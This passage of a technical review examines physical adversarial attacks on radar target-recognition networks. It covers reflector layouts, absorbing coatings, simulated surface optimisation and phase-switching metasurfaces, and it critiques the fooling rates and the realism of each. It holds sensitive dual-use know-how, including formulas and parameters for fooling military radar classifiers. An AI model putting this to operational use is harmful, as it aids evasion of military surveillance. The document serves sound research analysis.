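Three reflectors spaced 120° apart cover 270° of azimuth and leave a quarter of the circle with no strong return. If coverage alone mattered, the fooling rate would fall by a quarter, from 69.1% to about 52%. The result in the paper's first version was close to this, and Lemeire and colleagues concluded there that performance scales with angular coverage. The revised figure of 40.7% is well below 52%, so three optimised reflectors also do worse within the sectors they cover, which the loss of coverage does not explain.

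With eight reflectors, at least two are in view from any direction, and the success rate rises to 82.2%. If each of the two had an independent 69.1% chance of fooling the network, the combined rate would be 90.5%. The lower result suggests that some views are hard to attack wherever the reflectors are placed, but the search may also have missed the best arrangement because it had to choose 25 numbers instead of 13.

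Spacing four reflectors evenly guarantees full coverage but restricts the search. In the first version, the search reached 65.8% when all four azimuths were free and 60.1% when Lemeire and colleagues fixed them at 90° steps from a set starting direction. The revision keeps the 90° steps but leaves the starting direction free.

Differences of a few percentage points deserve little weight. In the first version, which used differential evolution instead of a genetic algorithm, the rate ranged from 59.1 to 65.8% across nine settings of the same search.

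### How many training views the attack needs

The clearest evidence that averaging over directions helps comes from changing only the number of training views. With views 90° apart, each reflector has about one training image per depression angle for its whole sector, and the fooling rate is 37.0%. Closely spaced views raise it to 69.1% with the same number of reflectors. The first version of the paper reported 52.5% for the 90° spacing and described the loss as slight, but in the revision this spacing reduces the fooling rate by almost half.

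With training views every 10°, the first version found only a small gap between these views and the unseen ones in between. Lemeire and colleagues attribute this to training the classifiers on randomly rotated images so that they ignore small rotations. A small change of azimuth alters the image smoothly, much as a rotation does, so a classifier may keep giving the same wrong answer. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a comparison with networks trained without rotations.

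Each unseen view in this test is at most 5° from a training view and shows the same vehicle on the same ground. The result is therefore evidence of interpolation between known directions, but it is little evidence about a second vehicle of the same type with its turret turned or its hatches open.

A fooling rate of 69.1% also means that the network still classifies the vehicle correctly in almost a third of the views it got right before the attack. The average does not show whether these views are spread evenly around the vehicle or concentrated on one side, which matters to an operator who can image the vehicle again from another angle.

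### When the attacker has a rough idea of the angle

A crew that parks a vehicle knows which way it faces, and may be able to guess which side a satellite will see. Lemeire and colleagues model this by giving the attacker an estimated direction that is correct to within an angle Δ in both azimuth and incidence. A single reflector points at the radar's estimated position, so the search only has to find the reflector's two ground coordinates. The search uses 40 candidates over 15 generations and one training image from the estimated direction.

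When Δ is zero, the fooling rate is 99.2%. The program scores the arrangement on the same image it used for the search, so this figure is the share of images in which it can find a suitable spot for one bright point, and doesn't measure whether the arrangement works from a new view.

As Δ grows, the test includes more views that the search never used, and the rate falls to 47.3% at 45°. The first version reported the same rate but described the uncertainty as 90°. The revised label fits the geometry better, because an error of up to 45° to either side spans the 90° sector that one trihedral covers.

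The rate drops from 99.2% to 47.3% because the reflector returns less energy far from its axis and because its position suits only the image in the middle of the sector. Averaging over many views when searching for the position could reduce the second effect. The four-reflector attack searches over many views, and its rate is 69.1% even though each trihedral also has to cover about 90°. An attacker who expected the radar somewhere within a 90° sector would probably do better than 47.3% by training on the whole sector, though Lemeire and colleagues do not report that test.

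### Why these rates can't be ranked against earlier attacks

SMGAA fooled AConvNet 60.4% of the time with one scatterer when the viewing angle was known. SAIPAS reached 69.1% with four reflectors and an unknown angle, although the radar usually detects only one of the reflectors at a time. The two experiments differ in almost everything that affects the rate, so the higher rate on a seemingly harder problem doesn't establish that SAIPAS is the stronger method.

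Brightness alone could reverse the order. Peng and colleagues normally kept scatterers from being brighter than the vehicle's brightest pixel, and SMGAA's fooling rate rose steeply when they let a scatterer slightly exceed that limit. Lemeire and colleagues instead based the reflectors' strength on the directions from which the vehicles look brightest, so a well-aimed reflector can be much brighter than a vehicle seen from a dimmer side.

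The permitted positions also differ. SMGAA can use the radar shadow, while SAIPAS only requires positions to be within the scene and does not check whether the vehicle blocks the beam. The test images and network training differ too, even for networks with the same name.

The result for an exactly known angle is closest to the earlier setting because the attacker has the same information about direction. Even so, Lemeire and colleagues decline to rank their 99.2% against other papers' results. They argue that fooling rates are directly comparable only when the attacks share the same limits on the perturbation, as pixel attacks usually do, and that a physical attack can reach a very high rate by giving up realism. A fair comparison would run each search with the same reflectors, brightness, permitted positions and images, then test every arrangement from directions not used in the search.

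## Changing the vehicle's own echo

A reflector adds a bright point to the image but leaves the vehicle's own scattering centres unchanged. An attacker can also change those scattering centres, either with a coating that absorbs part of the radar wave or with an electronic surface that alters the wave's phase as it reflects. Engineers can build both, but almost all attacks that use them against recognition networks exist only in simulation, and some require surface properties that no known material clearly provides.

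### How absorbing material works

Bare steel reflects nearly all of a radar wave. The simplest absorber, called a Salisbury screen, is a thin resistive sheet a quarter of a wavelength in front of the metal, which is 7.8 mm at 9.6 GHz. At that distance the incoming and reflected waves combine into the strongest possible electric field. The field drives currents in the sheet, which turn the wave's energy into heat. If the sheet's resistance matches the impedance of free space (377 ohms per square), nothing returns. For a gap d and a wavelength λ, the share of the power that returns is

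R = cot²(2πd/λ) / [4 + cot²(2πd/λ)]

The table applies this formula to a screen built for 9.6 GHz.

| Radar frequency | Power returned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.27 GHz | 85% | 0.7 dB |
| 5.4 GHz | 14% | 8.4 dB |
| 9.3–9.9 GHz (the MSTAR radar's band) | under 0.1% | over 30 dB |
| 16.7 GHz | 57% | 2.4 dB |
| 19.2 GHz | 100% | none |

At 19.2 GHz the gap is half a wavelength, so the field at the sheet is zero and the sheet absorbs nothing. A screen for 1.27 GHz would need a gap of 5.9 cm, which is a lot to add to a vehicle. Filling the gap with a material that slows the wave makes the absorber thinner. Stacking layers tuned to different frequencies widens the band it absorbs but makes it thicker.

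The values in the table are for an ideal flat sheet facing the radar. When the wave arrives at a slant, the effective gap shrinks and the resistance no longer matches. At 45° from the perpendicular, the same screen reduces the reflection by 10 to 12 dB, depending on polarisation, and at 60° by only 4 to 7 dB.

Many of a vehicle's bright points are corners, where the wave bounces at least twice and a coating absorbs some of it each time. If both plates of a two-plate corner carry the screen and the radar beam arrives along the diagonal, the wave meets each plate at 45° and loses 20 dB or more in total. But when the vehicle's flat side forms a corner with the ground, the coating absorbs energy at only one of the two bounces.

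A camouflage net can absorb or scatter the radar wave on its way to the vehicle and again on its way back. A net that removes three quarters of the power each way would weaken the vehicle's echo by 12 dB, although the net adds an echo of its own. *An Approach for SAR Feature Reconfiguring Based on Periodic Phase Modulation* (2025) describes nets, absorbers and corner reflectors as fixed devices that each have one effect and are easy to recognise in an image.

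An even coating of absorber over the whole vehicle helps hide it from radar. To attack a classifier, someone could instead coat only some parts, which changes the pattern of bright points in the radar image. *SAR-PATT* (2024), by Luo, Cao and colleagues, credits this idea to Ma and others, who argued in 2023 that covering part of a target with absorber would be enough to disturb recognition. Luo and colleagues name carbon fibres, nanotubes and graphene as possible absorbers, but they don't measure a coating or a net, so the paper doesn't show that a real product could produce the changes they simulate.

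### Optimising the surface in a simulator

*SAR-PATT* starts from a 3D model of a vehicle, whose surface is made of small triangles. RaySAR, an open-source simulator, follows rays from the radar to the model and back. It records where each echo appears to come from and how strong it is, then turns these points into an image. The attack has three stages.

The program first changes the strengths of the points in the list. It lowers

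L = c‖x′ − x‖² + H

where x and x′ are the strengths before and after the change, c is 1, and H is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the most likely wrong class. The first term keeps the changes small. The program also drops changes below a threshold, so that fewer points need altering. Over at most 50 steps, this pushes the network toward the wrong class that it already found most plausible.

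The program then looks for a surface that would produce those strengths. It assigns each altered point to the nearest triangle of the model. If several points are assigned to one triangle, the triangle takes its new value from the point that changed the most. A numerical search finds the scattering coefficient, a number between 0 and 1, at which RaySAR returns an echo as close as possible to the desired one.

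Finally, RaySAR renders the model again with the new coefficients, and the network classifies the result. This last stage was simulated, with no real radar or coated vehicle, although Luo and colleagues describe it as an attack in the physical world.

Luo and colleagues added a car, a jeep and a van to ten MSTAR classes, with 360 training and 360 test images of each new vehicle. They trained six networks on the 13 classes and attacked only the three new classes. The table gives fooling rates averaged over the six networks.

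| Vehicle | Triangles in the model | Points altered directly | Model rendered again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 207,830 | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Jeep | 93,927 | 77.1% | 67.0% |
| Van | 139,097 | 92.6% | 76.6% |

The abstract's "average fooling rate of up to 97.87%" is the car's average. The mean for all three vehicles is 80.5%. Results for individual networks vary much more. On VGG-16, the van's rate fell from 95.5% to 26.4% when the changes had to be made through the vehicle model's surface.

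Luo and colleagues link the drop to the triangles, because a large triangle may correspond to several points that need different values but can only have one coefficient. The altered triangles on the van were large. They also point out that the jeep has the fewest triangles and the lowest rate. The number of triangles can't fully explain the jeep's low rate, though, because it was already the lowest before the program assigned anything to triangles.

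The attack transfers unevenly between networks. Examples built on VGG-16 fooled the other five networks 77.5% of the time with the points altered directly, and 76.8% after rendering. Examples built on ResNet-50, DenseNet121 or MobileNetV2 transferred only about 40% of the time. Examples built on the other networks fooled VGG-16 less than 2% of the time on average. The 76.8% is higher than the rate on VGG-16 itself, which averages 60% over the three vehicles. The transfer test may have used only examples that had already worked, which would make transfer look easier than it is in a real black-box attack.

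Another test used five settings of the viewing angle between 19° and 27° and turned the vehicle through a full circle in each. On ResNet-50, the rates stayed near 100% for the car and the van and between 52 and 59% for the jeep. Luo and colleagues therefore call the attack robust. However, the program designs each surface for a given radar position, and they leave a surface that works from multiple views to future work. The test probably shows that a suitable surface exists for most directions, but a crew can't repaint a vehicle for each new direction as an aircraft flies past.

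The choice of vehicles also limits the result. The three attacked classes are simulated and the other ten are real recordings, so the networks could have learned to tell simulations from recordings as well as one vehicle from another. It is hard to guess how that affects the fooling rate, but the experiment provides little evidence about an attack on a recorded tank.

### Could anyone make the surface?

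Luo and colleagues suggest absorbers where the scattering coefficient has to fall and corner reflectors where it has to rise. The small size of the triangles is an obstacle to both. If the car has about 30 m² of surface, its 207,830 triangles average 1.4 cm² each, which makes them about half a wavelength across at 9.6 GHz. A corner reflector that small would return less than the grass in a single resolution cell, and an absorbing patch that small wouldn't behave like the wide sheet in the formula. Luo and colleagues hope to gather the altered triangles into larger areas, which would help.

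Another problem is that *SAR-PATT* adjusts only the diffuse part of the echo, which leaves in all directions and depends on the scattering coefficient. It assumes that objects usually scatter radar waves diffusely. By a common rule of thumb, a surface acts as a mirror when its bumps are lower than about an eighth of the wavelength, which is 3.9 mm here. Painted steel is far smoother, so a flat panel has little diffuse echo for a coating to remove. The strong echoes from corners involve mirror-like bounces, which the attack does not change.

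*SAR-AE-SFP* changes both parts of the echo, again in RaySAR. For each triangle it blends the vehicle's coefficient with that of the surrounding ground:

F′ = (1 − w)F_vehicle + wF_ground

where w is the weight to optimise. Since RaySAR isn't differentiable, the program raises the weights of a twentieth of the triangles by 0.001, renders the vehicle again, and checks how much the loss has changed. It makes 25 passes over the model. The loss is an average over images taken every 10° around the vehicle, so the search produces one surface for the full circle, where *SAR-PATT* designs one for each view.

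The experiment used six MSTAR vehicle types, but all the images were simulated. The networks classified the unaltered images perfectly. The attack reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to between 0 and 17% on four of the vehicles, but only to 81% on the fifth, an air-defence gun. Accuracy stayed at 100% on the sixth, an armoured personnel carrier. *SAR-AE-SFP* suggests that the carrier's outline and texture differ too much from those of the other classes for any network to confuse it with them.

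In tests on the tank against ten networks, the attack worked 58 to 100% of the time on convolutional networks, but only 17% and 31% of the time on two transformers, a newer design that relates all parts of an image to one another. Success also varied with direction, averaging 84% in the best 60° sector and 48% in the worst when the finished surface was rendered at every degree of azimuth. In a further test that altered one component of the tank at a time, a single large component produced most of the effect, which suggests that a few large panels could produce much of the same effect as thousands of triangles.

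In a control test, random changes to the coefficients lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on only one of the six vehicles, to 89%. This is useful evidence, but a plain, even coat of absorber would be a more demanding control, and *SAR-AE-SFP* doesn't test one. Such a coat would make the vehicle more like the ground, as does every change the paper allows, and it might fool the network nearly as often without any knowledge of it. Some examples worked better on other networks than on the one they were built for, which is consistent with this possibility. *SAR-AE-SFP* attributes much of the effect to a change in contrast between vehicle and background.

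For the same reason, its surfaces are the easiest to relate to known materials. Camouflage nets and rough absorbing covers are meant to make a vehicle reflect more like grass. Using one blend per panel seems feasible, although nobody could give each of thousands of triangles its own blend.

*A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition* (Ruan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to corner reflectors. Adding the reflectors made a classifier fail 12.2% of the time. Changing their reflection coefficient raised the failure rate to 15.6%, changing the scattering coefficient raised it to 72.2%, and changing the roughness raised it to 85.6%.

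The result for roughness needs particular caution if the simulation used RaySAR's formula for mirror-like reflection, which *SAR-AE-SFP* gives as

I = F_s (N·H)^(1/F_r)

F_s is the reflection coefficient, F_r is the roughness, N is the direction the surface faces, and H is the direction halfway between the incoming and outgoing rays. Raising F_r widens the reflection but leaves its peak just as bright, whereas a real rough surface spreads the same energy over a wider area, so its peak gets dimmer. Raising F_r in the formula therefore adds energy that has no source, which no material can reproduce.

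The SAR sticker, which Yu and others proposed in 2023, is less physical than its name suggests. Ruan and colleagues classify it as a digital attack, in which someone inserts a patch into the finished image. Zhang and colleagues, who included two of the sticker's inventors, later combined altered regions on the vehicle with background reflectors. They wrote in 2024 that research on SAR attacks had so far dealt only with the image domain. A sticker on a vehicle would need a material that returns a chosen brightness in each cell, which a printed film can't do.

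### Surfaces that switch

A metasurface is a panel of many small elements, each smaller than the wavelength, whose shape and circuitry determine how the panel reflects. Diodes in the elements can switch the panel between two states that reflect the wave with opposite phases. *Time-varying metasurfaces for broadband spectral camouflage* (2020) cites early work on such panels, called phase-switched screens, by Tennant (1997) and Tennant and Chambers (1998).

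If the panel spends half of each cycle in either state, it multiplies the echo by +1 and −1 in turn. The average is zero, so nothing remains at the original frequency. The energy moves to frequencies on either side, offset by odd multiples of the switching frequency f_s, with amplitudes

A_n = 2 sin(nπ/2) / (nπ)

The first two components, at +f_s and −f_s, each carry 40.5% of the power, and the next two, at three times that offset, each carry 4.5%.

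Because the processor reads an echo's timing from the chirp's frequency, it puts the shifted echo at the wrong distance. *An Approach for SAR Feature Reconfiguring Based on Periodic Phase Modulation* gives the displacement in range as

d_x = c n f_s / (2K)

where K is the slope of the chirp in hertz per second. With the pulse that Lemeire and colleagues assume (591 MHz in 5 microseconds), a panel that switches 3.9 million times a second disappears from its true position. Copies of it appear 5 m nearer and 5 m farther away, with fainter copies at 15 m. AConvNet's input patch covers about 18 m, so it would include the first pair and leave out the second.

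The panel moves the wave's energy from one place to another instead of absorbing it, so concealing a panel this way leaves a row of false points whose symmetry can reveal it. An irregular switching pattern spreads the energy more evenly. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Research on Manipulation Method of SAR Target Feature Based on Phase-Switched Screen*, vary the phase irregularly both within each pulse and from pulse to pulse, and check the effect in simulations using measured SAR data.

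An attacker who uses a metasurface against a classifier optimises the surface's switching pattern instead of a reflector's position. SAR-GPA, by Liu, Xia and Lei, was an early attempt to design phase sequences for this purpose. Xia, Liu and Li followed it with SAR-PeGA, which adjusts the phase of the reflected signal so that the disturbance enters the radar with the echo and passes through its processor. MIGAA, which Xie, Peng and others presented in July 2024, also designs its perturbation around the interference that a metasurface can produce.

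These attacks rely on more realistic materials than *SAR-PATT* does, because two-state panels exist. *SAR-AE-SFP* still classes SAR-PeGA as pseudo-physical because the method starts from a single still image and doesn't model how the disturbance changes as the target moves.

### What the surface must know about the radar

Removing a panel's echo from its true position takes little knowledge of the radar. The radar's frequency has to lie within the panel's working band, and the panel has to switch through several cycles in each pulse. Unlike a fixed reflector used for cancellation, the panel doesn't have to be at an exact distance from the radar, because the echoes from its two states cancel each other over time. If the two phases differ by 170° instead of 180°, less than 1% of the echo's power stays at the true position (−21 dB). At 160°, 3% stays (−15 dB).

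Putting the copies in chosen places takes much more, and an attack on a classifier depends on their places. The range formula contains the chirp slope, so an estimate that is 10% off moves every copy 10% too far or not far enough. The position along the flight path depends on how the switching lines up with successive pulses. If a whole number of switching cycles fits between two pulses, the copies line up with the panel in range. If a fraction of a cycle is left over, the phase of the n-th copy advances a little with each pulse, as it would for an object farther along the track. The copy moves by

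d_y = (t/T) × n f_s V / K_a, with K_a = 2V²/(λR)

where t is the leftover time, T is the interval between pulses, V is the aircraft's speed and R is its closest distance.

The position of the first copy is extremely sensitive to the switching frequency and the pulse rate. For a radar moving at 50 m/s, at a range of 4,500 m and sending 1,200 pulses a second, changing a 3.9 MHz switching frequency by 1 Hz moves the copy 1.4 m along the track. About 3,300 switching cycles fit between two pulses, so misjudging the pulse rate by a thousandth of a hertz moves the copy 4.6 m. That is most of a vehicle's length and would ruin a pattern that an optimiser had placed to the nearest pixel.

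A receiver on the vehicle could restart the pattern whenever a pulse arrives, which would remove most of this error. The vehicle would then need a sensor, fast electronics, power, and estimates of the aircraft's speed and distance, though it still wouldn't transmit. A radar that changed its chirp or pulse interval from pulse to pulse would make all of this harder.

*An Approach for SAR Feature Reconfiguring Based on Periodic Phase Modulation* uses both formulas in reverse. It starts from the bright points of a desired object and searches for the switching settings that would make several panels produce them. It reports images with the features of a truck and of a passenger plane, correct to within the radar's resolution. Panels that can imitate a truck could presumably also add the few points that confuse a classifier, but the method is designed to produce a likeness and doesn't optimise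 against a network.

### Measurements on real panels

In laboratory measurements from *Spread-Spectrum Selective Camouflaging based on Time-Modulated Metasurface* (2019), a switched panel spread an object's echo over so many frequencies that an ordinary radar near 10 GHz no longer detected it. A friendly radar still detected it, with a signal about 19 dB above the noise, despite interference from another transmitter.

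Panels with continuously adjustable phase can avoid the symmetrical copies. If the phase rises steadily through a full cycle and then starts again, nearly all the energy moves to one side of the original frequency. *Broadband Radar Invisibility with Time-Dependent Metasurfaces* (2021) reports a phase range of 330°, which in theory would put about 98% of the reflected power into a single shifted echo. The experiment used this repeating phase rise to offset the Doppler shift of a moving target, so that the target's phase stayed almost constant. Slight shaking of the moving platform prevented perfect cancellation of the Doppler shift, and the panel, meant to change only the phase, also changed the echo's strength.

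The most relevant hardware comes from two 2025 papers by the same group. In *Time-Modulated Metasurface-Assisted Moving Target Jamming for Synthetic Aperture Radar*, Ding, Mu and colleagues (2025) built a panel and measured its phase control for waves arriving head-on and at a slant. In their experiments, a SAR mode that looks for moving vehicles detected several false ones, with adjustable spacing and strength. *Dual-Polarized and Conformal Time-Modulated Metasurface-Based 2-D Jamming Against SAR Imaging Systems* (2025) describes a flexible panel that handles two polarisations, which the group built and measured both flat and curved, as it might sit on a vehicle. The paper tests the effect on images with simulated data and data from the RadarSat-2 satellite, so the panel's measured behaviour and the false targets in the images are separate pieces of evidence. Neither paper tests whether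 a network misnames a real vehicle.

*Programmable Electromagnetic Space via Metasurface Clusters* (2026) comes closer to changing an object's identity. In an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves, groups of panels imitated the radar cross-sections of three reference objects under three directions of illumination. The patterns matched closely, except for small errors in the peak directions. However, a classifier uses the separate positions of many scattering centres, and two objects with the same total cross-section in a given direction can still look different in a fine-grained image.

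The directions in the chamber were also known in advance. *Metasurface-Enabled Superheterodyne Transmitter for Arbitrary-Order Modulation with Spatially Isotropic Symbol Distribution* (2024) identifies two main obstacles to using metasurfaces as decoys that imitate Doppler signals. The radar's position is unknown, and a panel's signal usually varies with direction, so receivers in different places record different versions, which reveals that the signal is artificial. The paper proposes a panel that sends the same signal in every direction, which would address both problems for a Doppler radar. In an imaging radar, the positions of the resulting points would still depend on the radar's chirp, pulse rate and flight path.

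## Whether results in simulation would hold in the field

In simulation, four reflectors placed by Lemeire and colleagues fooled AConvNet 69.1% of the time. Predicting a similar rate against a radar system in service takes five further assumptions:

1. The image of a vehicle with reflectors is the sum of their separate images.
2. The simulated reflectors are as bright, compared with the vehicle, as real ones would be.
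3. The attacker has the recognition model, or a substitute that is close enough.
4. Vehicles in the field look to the model much as they do in MSTAR.
5. A crew can put the reflectors where the program wants them and keep them there.

Some errors in these assumptions would weaken a real attack and others would strengthen it, so the simulated rate isn't simply an upper limit.

### Adding the reflectors to the recording

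Lemeire and colleagues write the first assumption as

O(S + R) ≈ O(S) + O(R)

where S is the scene without reflectors, R is the set of reflectors, and O is everything that the radar and its processor do to make an image. They justify it by treating the total echo as a sum over separate scattering centres, with each trihedral as one such centre, and by the linearity of the processing. They also acknowledge that the sum leaves out waves that bounce between the hull and a reflector, and objects that block one another from the radar.

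Bounces between the vehicle and a reflector are more likely to matter when the reflector is a trihedral, because a trihedral sends a wave back toward wherever it came from. Suppose a trihedral stands on the ground 1.5 m in front of a flat, upright hull side, with its opening toward the vehicle and its back to the radar. The simulation gives the trihedral no echo from this direction. In reality, part of the wave would pass over the reflector, bounce off the hull into the opening, return to the hull and travel back to the radar. This path is as long as the path to a reflector 1.5 m behind the hull's surface, so a bright point that is missing from the simulated image would appear inside the vehicle's outline. Wheels, tracks and sloping armour would weaken this echo or send it elsewhere.

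The vehicle can also block the radar's view of a reflector, and a reflector on the ground in the vehicle's radar shadow returns almost nothing. The search doesn't link a reflector's position to the direction it faces, so it can place one where the vehicle hides it for much of the sector it is meant to cover. Lemeire and colleagues say this may overstate the coverage. If the four reflectors contribute equally and one stays hidden throughout its sector, the fooling rate would drop from 69.1% to about 52%.

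A reflector also blocks part of the scene behind it. A reflector 30 cm high casts a shadow 1.1 m long at a depression angle of 15°, which could darken the bottom of the hull. Adding the two images can't reproduce this, because the sum still contains the echo that the reflector would have blocked.

When a reflector shares a resolution cell with part of the vehicle, their echoes interfere, and the result depends on their phases. SMGAA ignores phase by adding magnitudes. Lemeire and colleagues take the magnitude at the end of their simulated processing, but they don't make clear whether they add the recording before or after that step. The error from ignoring phase shrinks as the reflector gets stronger. If its amplitude is ten times that of everything else in the cell, the phase changes the result by at most 10%. A 15 cm triangular trihedral on open ground, seen along its axis, has more than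 15 times the amplitude of the grass in its cell, so the error is under 7%.

The sum is therefore a good approximation for a reflector that faces the radar from open ground, but a much worse one for a reflector on or right beside the hull. SAIPAS allows both placements. A more careful simulation could check lines of sight with a rough 3D model of the vehicle and average over random phases, without new radar recordings. Capturing the bounces between the vehicle and the reflectors would require an electromagnetic simulation of them together.

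### Calibrating the brightness

Fooling rates are very sensitive to how bright the added points are, as the tests that relaxed SMGAA's brightness limit showed.

Lemeire and colleagues have to choose how bright to make their reflectors because they treat MSTAR's pixel values as a relative scale with no known link to RCS. They take the brightest pixel of each class from the direction in which that class looks brightest, and average these values over the ten classes. They assign half of this average to a 30 cm trihedral seen along its axis. They argue that this keeps the reflectors within the range of the vehicles' own strong scattering centres.

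Whether the chosen intensity is realistic depends partly on the shape of the reflector's plates. Suppose the average brightest pixel corresponds to an RCS of 300 m² (25 dBsm), somewhat above the 20 dBsm that Raynal and colleagues reported as the average for large vehicles seen from the side. If half the intensity means half the pixel value, the simulated reflector has a quarter of that RCS, or 75 m². A real 30 cm trihedral with square plates has a peak RCS of 313 m², about 6 dB more than the simulated reflector. With triangular plates, the peak is 35 m², about 3 dB less than the simulated reflector.

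A builder could easily correct an error of this size by changing the reflector's edge length, because RCS grows with the fourth power of that length. In this example, a square trihedral with 21 cm edges or a triangular one with 36 cm edges would match the simulated strength. A wrong calibration therefore mostly changes which reflector the results apply to. An unnoticed error does more harm, because the search fits the positions to a particular brightness. Raynal and colleagues published calibrated values from a database that includes MSTAR, so researchers could probably replace the arbitrary scale with a physical one.

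### Attacking an unknown model

Someone who wants to fool a military classifier is unlikely to have its weights. Lemeire and colleagues tested transfer by optimising reflectors on one of five networks and trying them on the others. Layouts optimised on AConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Layouts optimised on the other networks were less effective on a new one, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool throughout. In SMGAA's white-box tests with three scatterers, AlexNet was also the easiest of eight networks to fool and MobileNetV2 the hardest, so the 76.9% may be due as much to AlexNet's vulnerability as to the attack.

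All five networks were trained on MSTAR, so the test covers an attacker who doesn't know the network's design but has its training data. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, argue that such tests can mislead, because a defender would protect the measured images as well as the model. They therefore give the attacker only synthetic images. They reason that an attacker knows its own vehicles and can learn the radar's frequency, resolution and viewing geometry from intelligence and received signals, which is enough to simulate radar images and train a substitute network on them.

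The experiments use SAMPLE, a US Air Force Research Laboratory dataset that pairs 1,345 measured images of ten military vehicles with simulated images of the same vehicles from the same directions. A ResNet-18 network trained on the simulated images recognised over 99.9% of them, but only 66.5% of the measured ones. Attacks were also weaker when they were built using a network trained on simulated images. Six attacks that alter pixels fooled eleven networks 25 to 43% of the time on average when built this way, compared with 47 to 80% when built using a network trained on measured images.

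Peng and colleagues then modify the substitute so that its attacks carry over better, still without any measured images. They estimate how well the attacks will transfer with

T = ½ [cos(g*(x), g*(x + n)) + cos(g*(x), g(x))]

Here x is a simulated image and n is random noise representing the unknown differences between simulated and measured images. The loss gradient is g for the original substitute and g* for the modified one, and cos is close to 1 when two gradients point in nearly the same direction. T is therefore high when noise barely changes the gradient and the modified network still behaves much like the original. They retrain the weights to make the gradient steadier under noise, then adjust two settings of the network's architecture to raise T.

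In one comparison, modifying the substitute model lowered its accuracy on measured images from 66.5% to 46.8% but raised the success rate of its attacks from 25.0% to 45.2%. An attacker therefore can't pick the best substitute by its accuracy.

Peng and colleagues tested scatterers as well as pixel changes. They computed three SMGAA scatterers for each of 100 simulated images and added them to the matching measured images. The table gives the percentage of measured images that each network then misclassified.

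| Network under attack | Original substitute | Modified substitute |
|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 31 | 40 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 28 | 35 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 28 |
| VGG16 | 25 | 38 |
| **Average** | **26.25** | **35.25** |

These rates are far below the 87.2% that three scatterers averaged in white-box tests on MSTAR. But the 26.25% is close to the 25.7% they averaged in 2022, when attacks built on one network were tested on another trained on the same measured images. The datasets and networks differ, so the match may be a coincidence. It would fit the explanation that a scatterer attack loses most of its strength when it is used against a different network, and that the switch to synthetic data reduces it only slightly further.

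With 100 images, the rate for any single network could be off by about nine percentage points by chance. The gain from the modified substitute appears on all four networks, which makes it more credible than a gain on one network alone.

The experiment still gives the attacker unrealistic advantages. Each simulated image has the same viewing angle as the measured one, so the attacker in effect knows where the radar will be, and SMGAA can still put scatterers in the vehicle's shadow. The networks under attack had also trained on all the measured images, including the test images, and it is hard to tell whether this makes the attack look stronger or weaker. In a separate test with pixel attacks, Peng and colleagues trained the substitute and victim networks on different random 70% shares of the data, and the attacks transferred less well.

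Neither paper combines synthetic training data with an unknown viewing angle. SAMPLE covers only 70° of azimuth, so it can't be used to search all 360°. A test that combined the two conditions would probably give a rate well below 69.1%. A system like Sandia's, which trains entirely on simulated images, might be an exception, because an attacker with similar computer models of the vehicles could perhaps build a closer substitute for it.

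Without the defender's software, a real attacker also has no way to check whether its reflectors work, and may not want to rely on a layout that fails two times out of three.

### What networks learn from MSTAR

*Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) reports that MSTAR's images of a vehicle class often all share the same background. A network can then identify the vehicle from the background. Shaya blanked out the middle 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 chip and trained a network on the remaining 16-pixel-wide frame of ground. It identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A network given only the middle 64 by 64 pixels scored 98.5%. Either part of the image is enough for a good score, so these tests don't show which part a network relies on when it has both.

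Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. They split each image into clutter (c), target (t) and shadow (s), and recorded the network's score v for the correct class with different regions visible. Faint noise replaced the hidden regions. The credit for clutter is the average amount that it adds to the score, over every order in which the three regions could appear:

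φ_c = ⅓[v(c) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(c,t) − v(t)] + ⅙[v(c,s) − v(s)] + ⅓[v(c,t,s) − v(t,s)]

Here v(∅) is the score when all three regions are hidden. In eight networks trained on whole images, clutter received 27 to 50% of the credit. In AConvNet, clutter received 36%, the vehicle 45% and the shadow 20%. For the four classes that stand out least from the ground, the vehicle's pixels lowered AConvNet's score for the correct answer.

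Li and colleagues attribute part of the networks' reliance on background clutter to the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the ground's, which differs between classes in the same way in the training and test images. Randomising the ratio reduced this reliance, but large networks still used the ground's texture.

SAIPAS attacks AConvNet, and Lemeire and colleagues note that all the images of a class show the same physical scene. The search therefore optimises and tests each layout on a patch of grass that the network partly recognises. The network had also trained on many of the test images, which Lemeire and colleagues included to get closely spaced viewing directions. A reflector might succeed by disturbing the background cue, for instance by changing how bright the ground looks after scaling. The same reflector might have less effect on a network trained on varied ground, which would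 lack that cue. It might also have more effect, because the ground in MSTAR helps the network classify the target correctly and the reflector has to overcome that help. Results from MSTAR alone can't show which of these effects is larger.

Newer data alone doesn't remove the problem. On the standard split of ATRNet-STAR, which includes several scenes, Shaya's network scored 63.3% with the vehicle removed, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Shaya then trained networks on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Accuracy fell from 96.8% on the familiar scenes to 22.8% on the new ones. It rose to 30.8% when the images contained only the vehicle, so the unfamiliar ground was causing some of the errors. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, reached only 16.8% on the new scenes.

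A fooling rate counts only images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, so the same rate means a smaller drop in accuracy when accuracy is already this low. On MSTAR, a rate of 69.1% takes accuracy from about 99% to about 31%. On Shaya's new scenes, it would take accuracy from 22.8% to 7%, but the operator would have had little reason to trust the software even before the attack. Attacks are most useful against a classifier that works well in the field, and tests on networks trained only on MSTAR give little evidence of how such a classifier would respond to reflectors.

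SMGAA, the On-Target Scatterer Attack and SAIPAS all use MSTAR. A better test would be to optimise a layout in one scene and try it in another. ATRNet-STAR might allow this if it has enough viewing directions for the same vehicle in each scene.

### Putting the reflectors in place

The SAIPAS search gives each reflector two coordinates on a flat map, which a crew would have to convert into a position on the vehicle or the ground. The search does not account for the vehicle's shape. Lemeire and colleagues warn that a reflector could obstruct moving parts or optical sensors, or end up on a load-bearing part of the vehicle.

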